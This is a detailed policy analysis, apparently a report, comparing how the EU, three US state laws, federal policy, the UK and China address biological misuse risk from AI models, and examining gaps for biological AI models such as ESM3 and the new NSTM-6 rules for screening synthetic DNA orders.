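- AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

In its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the verification organisations "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. This would test for biological risk more usefully than an audit of paperwork. But a company whose model raises concerns has little reason to volunteer, and neither bill restores the compulsory audit that was removed from SB 53.

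The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, under which a company must disclose risks and investors decide for themselves. It also observes that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard for AI models than for securities, because investors who ignore a disclosed risk lose their own money, while the victims of an outbreak would mostly be people who had never used the model or read its safety report. Disclosure protects them only if somebody with power over the developer acts on it.

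### Places without a binding duty

No general federal statute in the United States requires developers to test their models for biological risk or report the results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under all three state laws, the state can accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own, but Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

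In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so it overlaps with what Illinois will require. However, the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. How far Congress or the president could preempt the state laws is a separate question.

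The United Kingdom has no such statute either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this to a policy of regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Existing regulators apply their own rules in their own sectors. This can work for medical devices or credit decisions, which already have a regulator, but no sector regulator is responsible for the information a chatbot gives about pathogens. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced models but had not done so by mid-2025. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still lists no bill for the purpose. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible regulator that would set principles for advanced AI development and leave the detail to guidance.

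China's main document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025 under the country's cybersecurity standards committee. It warns that models trained on broad data, especially when connected to outside sources of knowledge, could enable extremists or terrorists to design and make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and so defeat existing controls. Among other measures, it says developers should keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data.

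The framework is non-binding guidance. China has binding rules for generative AI services open to the public, and some of these services must pass a security assessment before launch. A regulator could give the framework practical force by using it to decide what such an assessment should cover, but the framework does not specify what result on a biological test would count as a failure.

### A dangerous result before release

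Suppose that in March 2028 a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue is three weeks from releasing a model that took well over 10²⁶ operations to train. The developer's tests show that, without safeguards, the model gives material help with a biological weapon. The situation is realistic, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 after a similar finding. By March 2028 all three state laws will fully apply.

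| Regime | What the developer must do by release | When an authority learns of the result | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce the risk; under the code, release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | By release, through a report to the AI Office; up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim report first | There is no advance approval, but the Commission can request restriction or withdrawal and fine a refusal |
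| California | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of the assessment | When the public does, unless the risk also arises from internal use | No |
| New York | The same, with a disclosure statement already on file | The same, unless the new office has added a requirement | Not because of the test result |
| Illinois | The same, with a disclosure statement already on file | The same; the yearly audit may come months later | Not because of the test result |
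| US federal law | Nothing specific to AI | No set time | No specific power |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to AI | No set time | No specific power |
| China's framework | Guidance only | No set time | Not under the framework |

The state laws' incident deadlines don't apply to a test result, which is not a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The 15-day and 72-hour limits would normally start only after an attack. The quarterly summaries to state officials cover risks from the company's internal use of the model, so they need not include a finding about what outside customers might do with it. If the company shelved the model, it might never have to publish the finding, and developers of similar models would then learn nothing from it.

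The main constraint on the release in the three states is the company's own framework. If the company has promised there not to release such a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law. The state's attorney general could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.005% of this company's annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million. A company could treat the American penalty as a cost of doing business, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might expose internal documents.

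An employee who thought the safeguards inadequate could warn the Attorney General of California or Illinois before the release, but neither state's law lets the Attorney General block it. In the EU, the AI Office could act on similar information by evaluating the model or asking the company to hold it back. Three weeks would be very little time for a proper evaluation, so the Commission might have to intervene after the launch, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

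### Who sets the threshold

The most common criticism of these laws is that developers choose their own thresholds. Chan and colleagues observe that neither developers nor policymakers have set clear, consistently applied boundaries for the biological capabilities that pose the greatest risk. A company can therefore choose a threshold that its next model will not cross.

The best defence of the laws is that legislatures had no agreed threshold to write into them. A statutory threshold based only on how much AI helped novices with either computer-based tasks or laboratory work would have been badly wrong about the other. Letting companies set and publish their own thresholds at least allows outsiders to compare them.

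However, the state laws can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one, which gives companies a reason to promise little and keep their commitments vague. New York tries to limit this by requiring a description "in detail". A company can also revise its framework. SB 53 might treat Anthropic's redefinition of CB-2 as a material modification, which would require the company to publish and justify it within 30 days, but no California official could reject the new definition. The EU's position is stronger because the Commission can contest a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

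### What the public and the state can see

Critics also object that companies can black out parts of the documents they publish. All three state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that does this must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

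Some redaction is clearly right in biology, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself help an attacker. The objection to redaction is stronger when information is withheld from state governments, which could keep it confidential but have no routine right to the full versions of published documents. California and New York do not require companies to submit them, and officials in Illinois receive even the audit report in redacted form. Under the EU's code, by contrast, signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports largely without redactions. The states could do the same without making any dangerous details public.

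### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A compute threshold is based on the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to biological danger. A smaller model trained on a lot of biology data could give more dangerous help than a larger one trained without it. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the capable models each year. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

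Supporters reply that the threshold only decides who has to run tests, and that the tests then measure the danger. A crude figure has advantages for this purpose, because a company can work out before training whether the law will cover it, and an outsider has some chance of checking. A biological test, by contrast, can only be run once the model exists. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, although the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

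This reply works well for the largest companies, whose models are likely to be among the most capable in biology as in other subjects, but it is weaker for other companies. The revenue test does not measure danger, and it exempts a company with a very large model and few customers from the duty to assess catastrophic risk. The EU handles this better because it has no revenue test and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

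SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Someone who downloads a large open-weight model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training therefore appears to fall outside the law, even though the altered model may be more dangerous than the original. The Commission's guidelines have a similar limit. They generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original computation, and removing safeguards takes far less.

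## Why specialised biological AI models often fall outside AI law

The compute thresholds in these laws suit large language models, and biological AI models rarely come near them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, describes its database of 1,196 biological AI models in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Only a few of the models have an estimate of training computation, and those estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵) and a hundredth of the threshold in the three American state laws (10²⁶).

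Compute predicts danger even less well for these models than for general-purpose ones. NTI's *Risky Business* points out that a protein model needs less computation than a chatbot to become good enough to misuse, because it does not have to learn law, history or programming. Epoch AI adds that a shortage of good data seems to limit biological models more than a shortage of computing power does.

A law that covers only models able to write, speak or draw will also leave out a model that outputs a string of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

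Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's database, and few research groups have the lawyers and safety staff that a large AI company can assign to complying with a new rule. Companies produce a larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, partly because that group includes the leading language models.

Finally, biologists tend to publish their models. About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them and 23% with their parameters, while under 4% are available only through the developer's servers. Other researchers then build on these models. About one in five models in the database is an adapted version of an earlier one, and 58 of them derive from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A regulator trying to restrict such a family would have to deal with many developers in several countries.

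### ESM3 and the EU's AI Act

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, the successor to ESM-2, works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and function together. The user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model predicts a missing word. The company's paper *ESM3* describes using the model to design a new fluorescent protein, a harmless marker used by biologists. Only 58% of the new protein's sequence matches the closest known natural protein.

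*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the AI Act covers ESM3, a biological AI model. The act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose AI models, so they can cover ESM3 only if it counts as general-purpose. To qualify, a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many other products. The act does not define generality, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer an indicative test, under which a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

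ESM3 comes in three main sizes, and the published training figures put them in very different positions:

| Version | Who can use it | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, open | Anyone who downloads it | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 7 billion parameters | Users of the developer's servers | 2.5 × 10²² | 25% | 0.2% |
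| 98 billion parameters | Users of the developer's servers | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | About 11 times | 11% |

Only the largest version passes the compute part of the test. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ to the smallest version, but EvolutionaryScale's announcement shows that it belongs to the largest. The difference matters because the paper mostly concerns the version that anyone can download, which falls far below even the lower threshold.

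All three versions fail the language requirement, which is what excludes the largest one. The guidelines justify the focus on language by saying that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Their examples of models outside the rules include one trained to play chess and one trained to model weather or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues say that ESM3 takes in no human language at all. That is slightly too strong, since users can enter keywords for the function they want, but accepting keywords is very different from generating language.

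The act itself is less clear. One of its recitals says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting hidden parts of the data), should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 model fits that description. But the next recital gives only text, audio, images and video as examples, which suggests that legislators had in mind something broader than proteins. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

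Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, its training computation would be too low for the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as posing such risk, and the annex that guides these decisions lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Legislators thus seem to have expected that some biological models would be considered for designation, but the language test excludes them before that stage.

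The Commission does not appear to have changed this test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) expected the guidelines to evolve with the technology, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published on 30 July, still gives a threshold of 10²³ FLOP together with the ability to generate language, images or audio. Mayer Brown gives two release dates for the guidelines, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, whereas Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* dates them to 18 July 2025. The Commission may have reissued them, but if it did, it kept the language criterion.

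### Four ways to bring ESM3 in

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as posing systemic risk. They consider this the easiest short-term option. The Commission would have to justify the decision with evidence of high-impact capabilities, and it would be contradicting its own guidelines unless it revised them as well.
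- It could revise the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by counting models that do many different tasks within one field. The Commission can do this alone. However, a looser test could also bring in large models that have nothing to do with biology.
- Legislators could amend the act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the most robust solution, but amending an EU law takes a long time.
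- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which do not currently list biological AI models. Export controls would not stop misuse inside the EU. A proposed EU law on biotechnology could add risk assessments, but it is at an early stage.

Revising the guidelines alone would achieve little. The basic duties for general-purpose models mainly concern documentation, and Mayer Brown notes that openly licensed models are exempt from some of them. EvolutionaryScale would have to assess biological risk only if the Commission also designated ESM3. If the Commission dropped the language requirement but kept the indicative compute threshold, the open version of ESM3 would still fall below it.

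The bigger difficulty with designation is the limited evidence. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and experimentally unvalidated, and that their scheme compresses the practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, into a single step.

The paper also assumes that the three sizes of ESM3 have the same core functions, but EvolutionaryScale removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the open version's training data. In the developer's tests, this greatly reduced the model's accuracy on viral proteins and made little difference elsewhere. The paper therefore makes a good case that there is a gap in the law, but a weaker case that the open version of ESM3 is dangerous enough to designate.

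### The American threshold of 2023

The United States briefly had a rule that avoided the EU's language problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained mainly on biological sequence data to report to the Department of Commerce if training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for other models. The largest ESM3 model is well above the biological threshold, and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that developers have since trained genome models that also exceed it.

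The rule was limited even while it lasted. It would have missed most of the models in Epoch AI's database, including the two smaller versions of ESM3. A developer could also have avoided reporting by training a model below the 10²⁶ threshold on mixed data in which biology was a large minority. NTI complained that the government's guidance did not cover what should happen once officials had identified a risky model from a report. Still, officials would have learned from a report that a model existed, and they now have no routine way to find out.

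President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no equivalent federal rule appears to have replaced it. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) looked for one among 14 American policies and laws. A later executive order on AI emphasised removing barriers to development. Another order, on the safety of biological research, called for new policies on risky experiments and DNA orders but created no duty that begins when a model produces a design. Export controls cover some biological items but do not clearly list AI model parameters, and the relevant NIST documents are voluntary.

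A review by Manlangit and colleagues included four British policies and found no enforceable duty in them. They did the work at a weekend research event in April 2026 without an independent legal check, so they may have missed something. Later developments have not filled the gap, and the White House accord of September 2026 leaves out the university groups that make most biological models.

### How many models are risky or unprotected

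A gap in the law is serious only if some of the models in it are dangerous. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined this in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They rated 57 leading models on how useful their capabilities would be for misuse, how mature the technology was and how easily people could get it.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 models received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern, and another 15 received "Amber", meaning that someone should assess them individually. About three-fifths of the Red models were fully open source. The protein engineering category had the most cases needing immediate action.

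The 57 were a selection of the most advanced models, so the 23% rated of high concern cannot be generalised to all biological AI models. The index also keeps the models' names secret, which avoids helping attackers choose one but prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. A rating based on a model's theoretical capabilities does not measure uplift. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, stresses that the same models that speed up medical research could serve harmful ends, so a high score can reflect how useful a model is to scientists in general.

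Epoch AI measured how many developers describe any safeguards. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier count, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. For the newer database, Epoch AI searched for papers on models released since September 2024 and got about 34,000 results. Language models filtered these and extracted the details, and researchers checked every safeguard that the language models reported.

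Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had a documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models, which the database includes because biologists use them. About 95% of those language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% (roughly 17) of the other models.

Many of the models without safeguards probably don't need any. The database includes models for designing ordinary drugs and gene therapies, and a safeguard on a harmless model would add cost without making anybody safer. The count of models with safeguards could also be somewhat too low, because researchers checked the safeguards that the software found but not most of the papers where it found none. On the other hand, Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards work, and some are easy to remove.

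Neither project reports how many high-concern models lack effective safeguards, which is the number a regulator most needs. RAND is now building an observatory that will assess new models as they appear and give governments more detail than it gives the public. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models. The calculator could help a university group with no biosecurity specialist, but it will not certify that a model is safe.

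### Testing before release

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, want governments to evaluate the most capable biological models before release and impose safety measures where needed. In a later article, Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities instead of checking a model against a list of known pathogens, since such a list cannot include new ones. They would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a disease that spreads can do far more harm than a toxin that does not.

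In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues doubted that such tests were practical yet. They recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, consultation with experts, research on safeguards and voluntary guidelines for developers. They thought the risks were too poorly understood for well-targeted regulation. The Global Risk Index, which the centre helped to produce, is close to the kind of review they recommended.

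Their doubts are reasonable because an expert can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but often the only way to know whether a new protein works is to make it. That is slow and expensive, and making a dangerous protein would create the hazard the regulator wants to prevent. Computer-based tests would be cheaper and safer but would leave more doubt about what the model can do. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

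### Withholding data and vetting users

A developer can also leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, as EvolutionaryScale did for the open ESM3 and the Arc Institute did for the genome model Evo 2. This is attractive for open-weight models because it does not depend on monitoring users after release. However, Epoch AI warns that someone with the missing data can train the published model further and restore the capabilities the developer tried to exclude. The protection depends on how hard the data are to find and how much skill the extra training takes.

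Withholding viral data also hinders medical research. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model with data on the coronavirus spike protein, and that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. If every developer withheld viral data, legitimate virologists doing such work would have to build their own models or add the data themselves.

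Managed access is meant to avoid this by keeping the capability and restricting who can use it. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* outlines a framework in which the developer assesses a model's risk, offers different levels of access, and verifies that users have a legitimate purpose. EvolutionaryScale already does something similar with the two larger versions of ESM3, which users access through servers with safety filters.

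The main objection is that science depends on openness. EvolutionaryScale itself argues that sharing models and code speeds up research and helps people understand and reduce the risks. Researchers who cannot inspect or adapt a model find it harder to check published results or apply the model to new problems. A vetting system could also favour people at well-known universities over equally legitimate scientists elsewhere. Someone must also pay for servers and identity checks for as long as the model is in use, which is much harder for a university laboratory than for a company that sells access.

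Critics also question whether the danger justifies these costs. Even Pannu and colleagues, who favour early testing, acknowledge that only one of the capabilities of concern they list had been fully demonstrated in the laboratory. Basic measurements are still missing, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, such as what these models can do and how fast that is changing. The lack of evidence is a good argument against expensive duties for every developer, but a poor one against testing, since the evidence will stay weak without tests.

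A sensible rule would therefore apply to a small part of the field. The Frontier Model Forum similarly focuses its brief on models that contribute significantly to biological design and engineering, and largely sets aside those used for harmless classification or quality control. To identify risky models early, NTI suggests that regulators consider the amount and kind of training data as well as the compute used. Developers know before training whether their data include viruses that infect people, so a trigger based on data would be about as easy to apply in advance as a compute threshold and much more closely related to the danger.

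Even a well-chosen trigger would work only for future models. For models already published, screening by DNA suppliers is the more practical safeguard.

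## Rules for ordering synthetic DNA and for risky laboratory research

Synthesis screening works only if suppliers check orders well and customers cannot easily find a supplier that doesn't. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued NSTM-6, a policy meant to improve screening and make it harder to avoid. The government had rewritten its policy on dangerous laboratory research in July. Both policies followed from the same executive order of May 2025, and both mainly bind people who take federal money.

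### How a supplier screens an order

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence, a string of letters that stand for DNA's chemical units (nucleotides). The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The 2024 American framework required the software to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, according to a supplier guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). These checks should detect a dangerous piece inside a long, mostly harmless order.

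The framework defined a sequence of concern by its "best match", the known sequence it most resembled. If the best match belonged to an agent on a federal control list, the software flagged the order, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. The software also compared the protein that the DNA would produce, because many different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

Flagged orders are usually legitimate. Vaccine researchers need pieces of pathogens, and some genes in dangerous organisms have nothing to do with disease. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt matches that pose no known risk. For other matches, the supplier checks the customer, their institution and the intended use, then decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. It may also report a suspicious order to the authorities.

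Finally, the supplier keeps a record of who ordered what, so that investigators can trace material after an incident. The open letter of June 2026 that FAI helped to organise adds that records can also be used to connect several orders that look harmless individually, and that customers may be less likely to misuse an order if they know it is traceable.

Screening costs the supplier money. Gammack, who works at a company that makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. His company belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on a common screening protocol, but he calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

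### Sequences that resemble nothing on the list

Comparing orders with known sequences is less reliable for proteins designed with AI, which may keep a natural function even when their sequences are unfamiliar. ESM3's harmless fluorescent protein is one example. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software often missed them. It also found that updated software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

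The more ambitious remedy is to judge a sequence by what it does. This is much harder, because the software may have to predict the behaviour of a molecule that nobody has made before. Someone also has to decide which functions are dangerous enough to flag.

The 2024 framework scheduled a step toward screening by function for 13 October 2026. From that date, sequences of concern would include those known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from an organism that is not on any control list. This wording, which appears in a form for suppliers on omb.report, is narrower than "screening by function" suggests because it covers only sequences whose harmful role is already known. A supplier could meet the definition with a longer list of known sequences and still miss a new AI-designed sequence that works like one of them.

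### From voluntary guidance to NSTM-6

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that an attacker might not need a sample of a virus to make it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA suppliers used it voluntarily.

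The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance for suppliers in November 2009 and received 22 responses in 60 days. HHS released the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), in October 2010. It described how suppliers should check orders and customers, but no supplier had to follow it.

Nearly fourteen years passed before the government tied research funding to screening. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to reduce the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. Scientists with federal grants for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from companies that followed the framework, though a company's own attestation that it did so was enough.

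On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. Adding enforcement was reasonable, since a supplier's own word is weak evidence that its screening works. But the August 2025 deadline passed without a replacement, and the old framework's status became unclear. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that the administration "nixed" it. The responsible HHS office, ASPR, said only that agencies would revise or replace it, on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In early October 2026 Ram still expected the wider definition to take effect on the 13th. A supplier deciding that summer whether to pay for better software could have found sources to support either choice.

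NSTM-6 appeared 15 months after the deadline and 23 days after the wider definition was due. It phases in over 340 days, so it will not fully apply until October 2027, about three and a half years after the 2024 framework. The government got a stronger policy, but it could have written the same policy while enforcing the old framework.

### What the new policy requires

NSTM-6 is formally the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from a certified "Adherent Supplier". NTI sets out what a supplier has to do to qualify, and most of it goes further than the 2024 framework:

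| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | It attests that it follows the framework | It obtains certification |
| Shortest stretch to check | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of screening software | The supplier chooses, using NIST standards where they exist | The supplier must use a screener that NIST has verified |
| Suspicious orders | The supplier reports them | The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve |
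| Benchtop synthesisers | The manufacturer checks buyers and tracks legitimate use | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

A "screener" here is the company or software that compares the sequences. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions NIST has verified.

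The rule for benchtop machines is probably the biggest change. Until now the safeguard has been a check on the buyer, who might later sell the machine or let others use it. NSTM-6 requires separate authorisation for each job, which is much closer to how a supplier treats an order.

NIST has the most work to do. It must write the standards for screening and customer checks, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. American screening's ability to handle AI-designed sequences will depend heavily on that method. NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, posing as an attacker to see what gets through. This should make it easier to find suppliers that perform well in their documentation but not in practice.

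The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NSTM-6 also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. That law lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a colleague who notices a forbidden purchase may have a financial reason to report it.

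### Four orders

Suppose that in November 2027 four customers each want the same 1,500-nucleotide piece of DNA, part of which matches a regulated virus.

A virologist at a university with federal grants has to use an Adherent Supplier. The screener flags and reports any match in her order, and the supplier confirms who she is and why she needs the material. If her answers are satisfactory, she gets her DNA, perhaps a few days late, and the supplier keeps the record until at least 2035. If she used an uncertified supplier to save money, her university could lose federal funding even if her research was legitimate.

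A drug company that takes no federal money can order synthetic DNA from any supplier. If it chooses an Adherent Supplier, that supplier will probably screen the order in the usual way, because running one system is easier than running two. But NTI points out that the policy does not require suppliers to screen their private customers. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to seek certification.

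An individual working at home is in the same legal position as the drug company but would have more trouble with a careful supplier, because the customer check relies partly on an institution that can vouch for the buyer, and this buyer has none. The supplier might well refuse even an honest amateur. A careless supplier has no duty under NSTM-6 to ask any questions. Batalis objects to funding conditions because a lone attacker is unlikely to seek a government grant, and that objection applies to this order.

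The fourth customer wants to use a supplier abroad. If she has federal funding, the foreign company must have American certification, which gives exporters a reason to get it. Without federal funding, she can buy from any foreign company that will ship to her. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. That figure doesn't measure how much DNA each company ships, but a customer who wants to avoid screening needs only one company that will sell to her without it.

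### What the critics say

Biosecurity specialists have mostly welcomed NSTM-6 but have objected to parts of it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) summarises several of their reactions reported in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder. Because it covers only researchers with federal funding, he hopes it will also lead suppliers to screen every customer.

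NTI makes the same criticism of the policy's scope and adds that a later president could revise it. According to NTI, the text says agencies should implement the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". The policy provides no mechanism for doing this. The preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. A rule for publicly funded buyers can reduce that problem but not remove it.

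A screening rule that covers only some suppliers achieves less if attackers know which suppliers don't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists targets for 2030 set by Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They include more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, 90% of suppliers recognising sequences of concern in realistic tests, and attackers being unable to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. The 80% target makes little sense without the last one. If 80% of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a four-in-five chance of choosing one that screens, but an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening entirely.

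Esvelt also objects to the minimum of 50 nucleotides, because someone could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. The extra laboratory work gives some protection against beginners, most of whom failed at the DNA assembly task in the 2025 trial, but much less against trained people. However, a lower minimum would require suppliers to investigate many more innocent customers, because very short stretches match dangerous sequences by chance far more often.

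Records are a partial answer, as the signatories of the open letter argue, but each supplier sees only its own orders. Under NSTM-6, flagged orders go to the authorities, but an unscreened order cannot be flagged. Somebody would have to compare records across companies to notice the pattern, which would raise difficult questions about customers' trade secrets.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories, because the new requirement covers only new machines. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require this. A guide for manufacturers from the Center for Health Security (2024) explains that the 2024 framework made companies restrict sales of the special chemicals their machines need to legitimate users, even for machines bought before the framework existed. A synthesiser is of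 little use to an attacker without those chemicals, so if NSTM-6 has no similar rule, it is weaker than the 2024 framework on this point.

She also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Her points are reasons to expect less from screening, but they aren't arguments against having it.

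The most immediate problem may be NIST's funding. The policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money for so much work in so short a time. If NIST has not verified any screeners by October 2027, the government will have to delay the requirement or leave federally funded scientists with nowhere to buy DNA.

A House bill, H.R. 3029, would set aside $5 million a year from 2026 to 2030 for NIST's work on screening standards. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the money would come from funds already authorised for NIST's laboratories. Congress would still have to appropriate it, because authorisation only permits spending. Esvelt expects the policy to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers.

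### Bills that would cover every supplier

Congress could remove the biggest limitation by requiring all suppliers to screen. The open letter of 3 June 2026 asked it to do so before the end of the session. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the signatories included Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the Nobel laureate and protein designer David Baker, along with the heads of the three AI companies already mentioned. *Open Letter*, in the biotechnology magazine GEN, also mentions national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories.

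The DNA companies' support is the most informative, because they would have to pay for the screening. They also have a commercial motive, since a universal rule would impose the same costs on competitors that do not screen now. This motive doesn't weaken the case for the rule but is a reason to read the details carefully. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks for American screening policy. Large suppliers might, for instance, favour certification requirements that a small new company could not afford.

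The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article supporting the bill, says that it would cover every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers. That would include the foreign supplier in the fourth order above, although an American regulator would struggle to punish a company with no office or assets in the country. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers. The Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would be responsible for acting.

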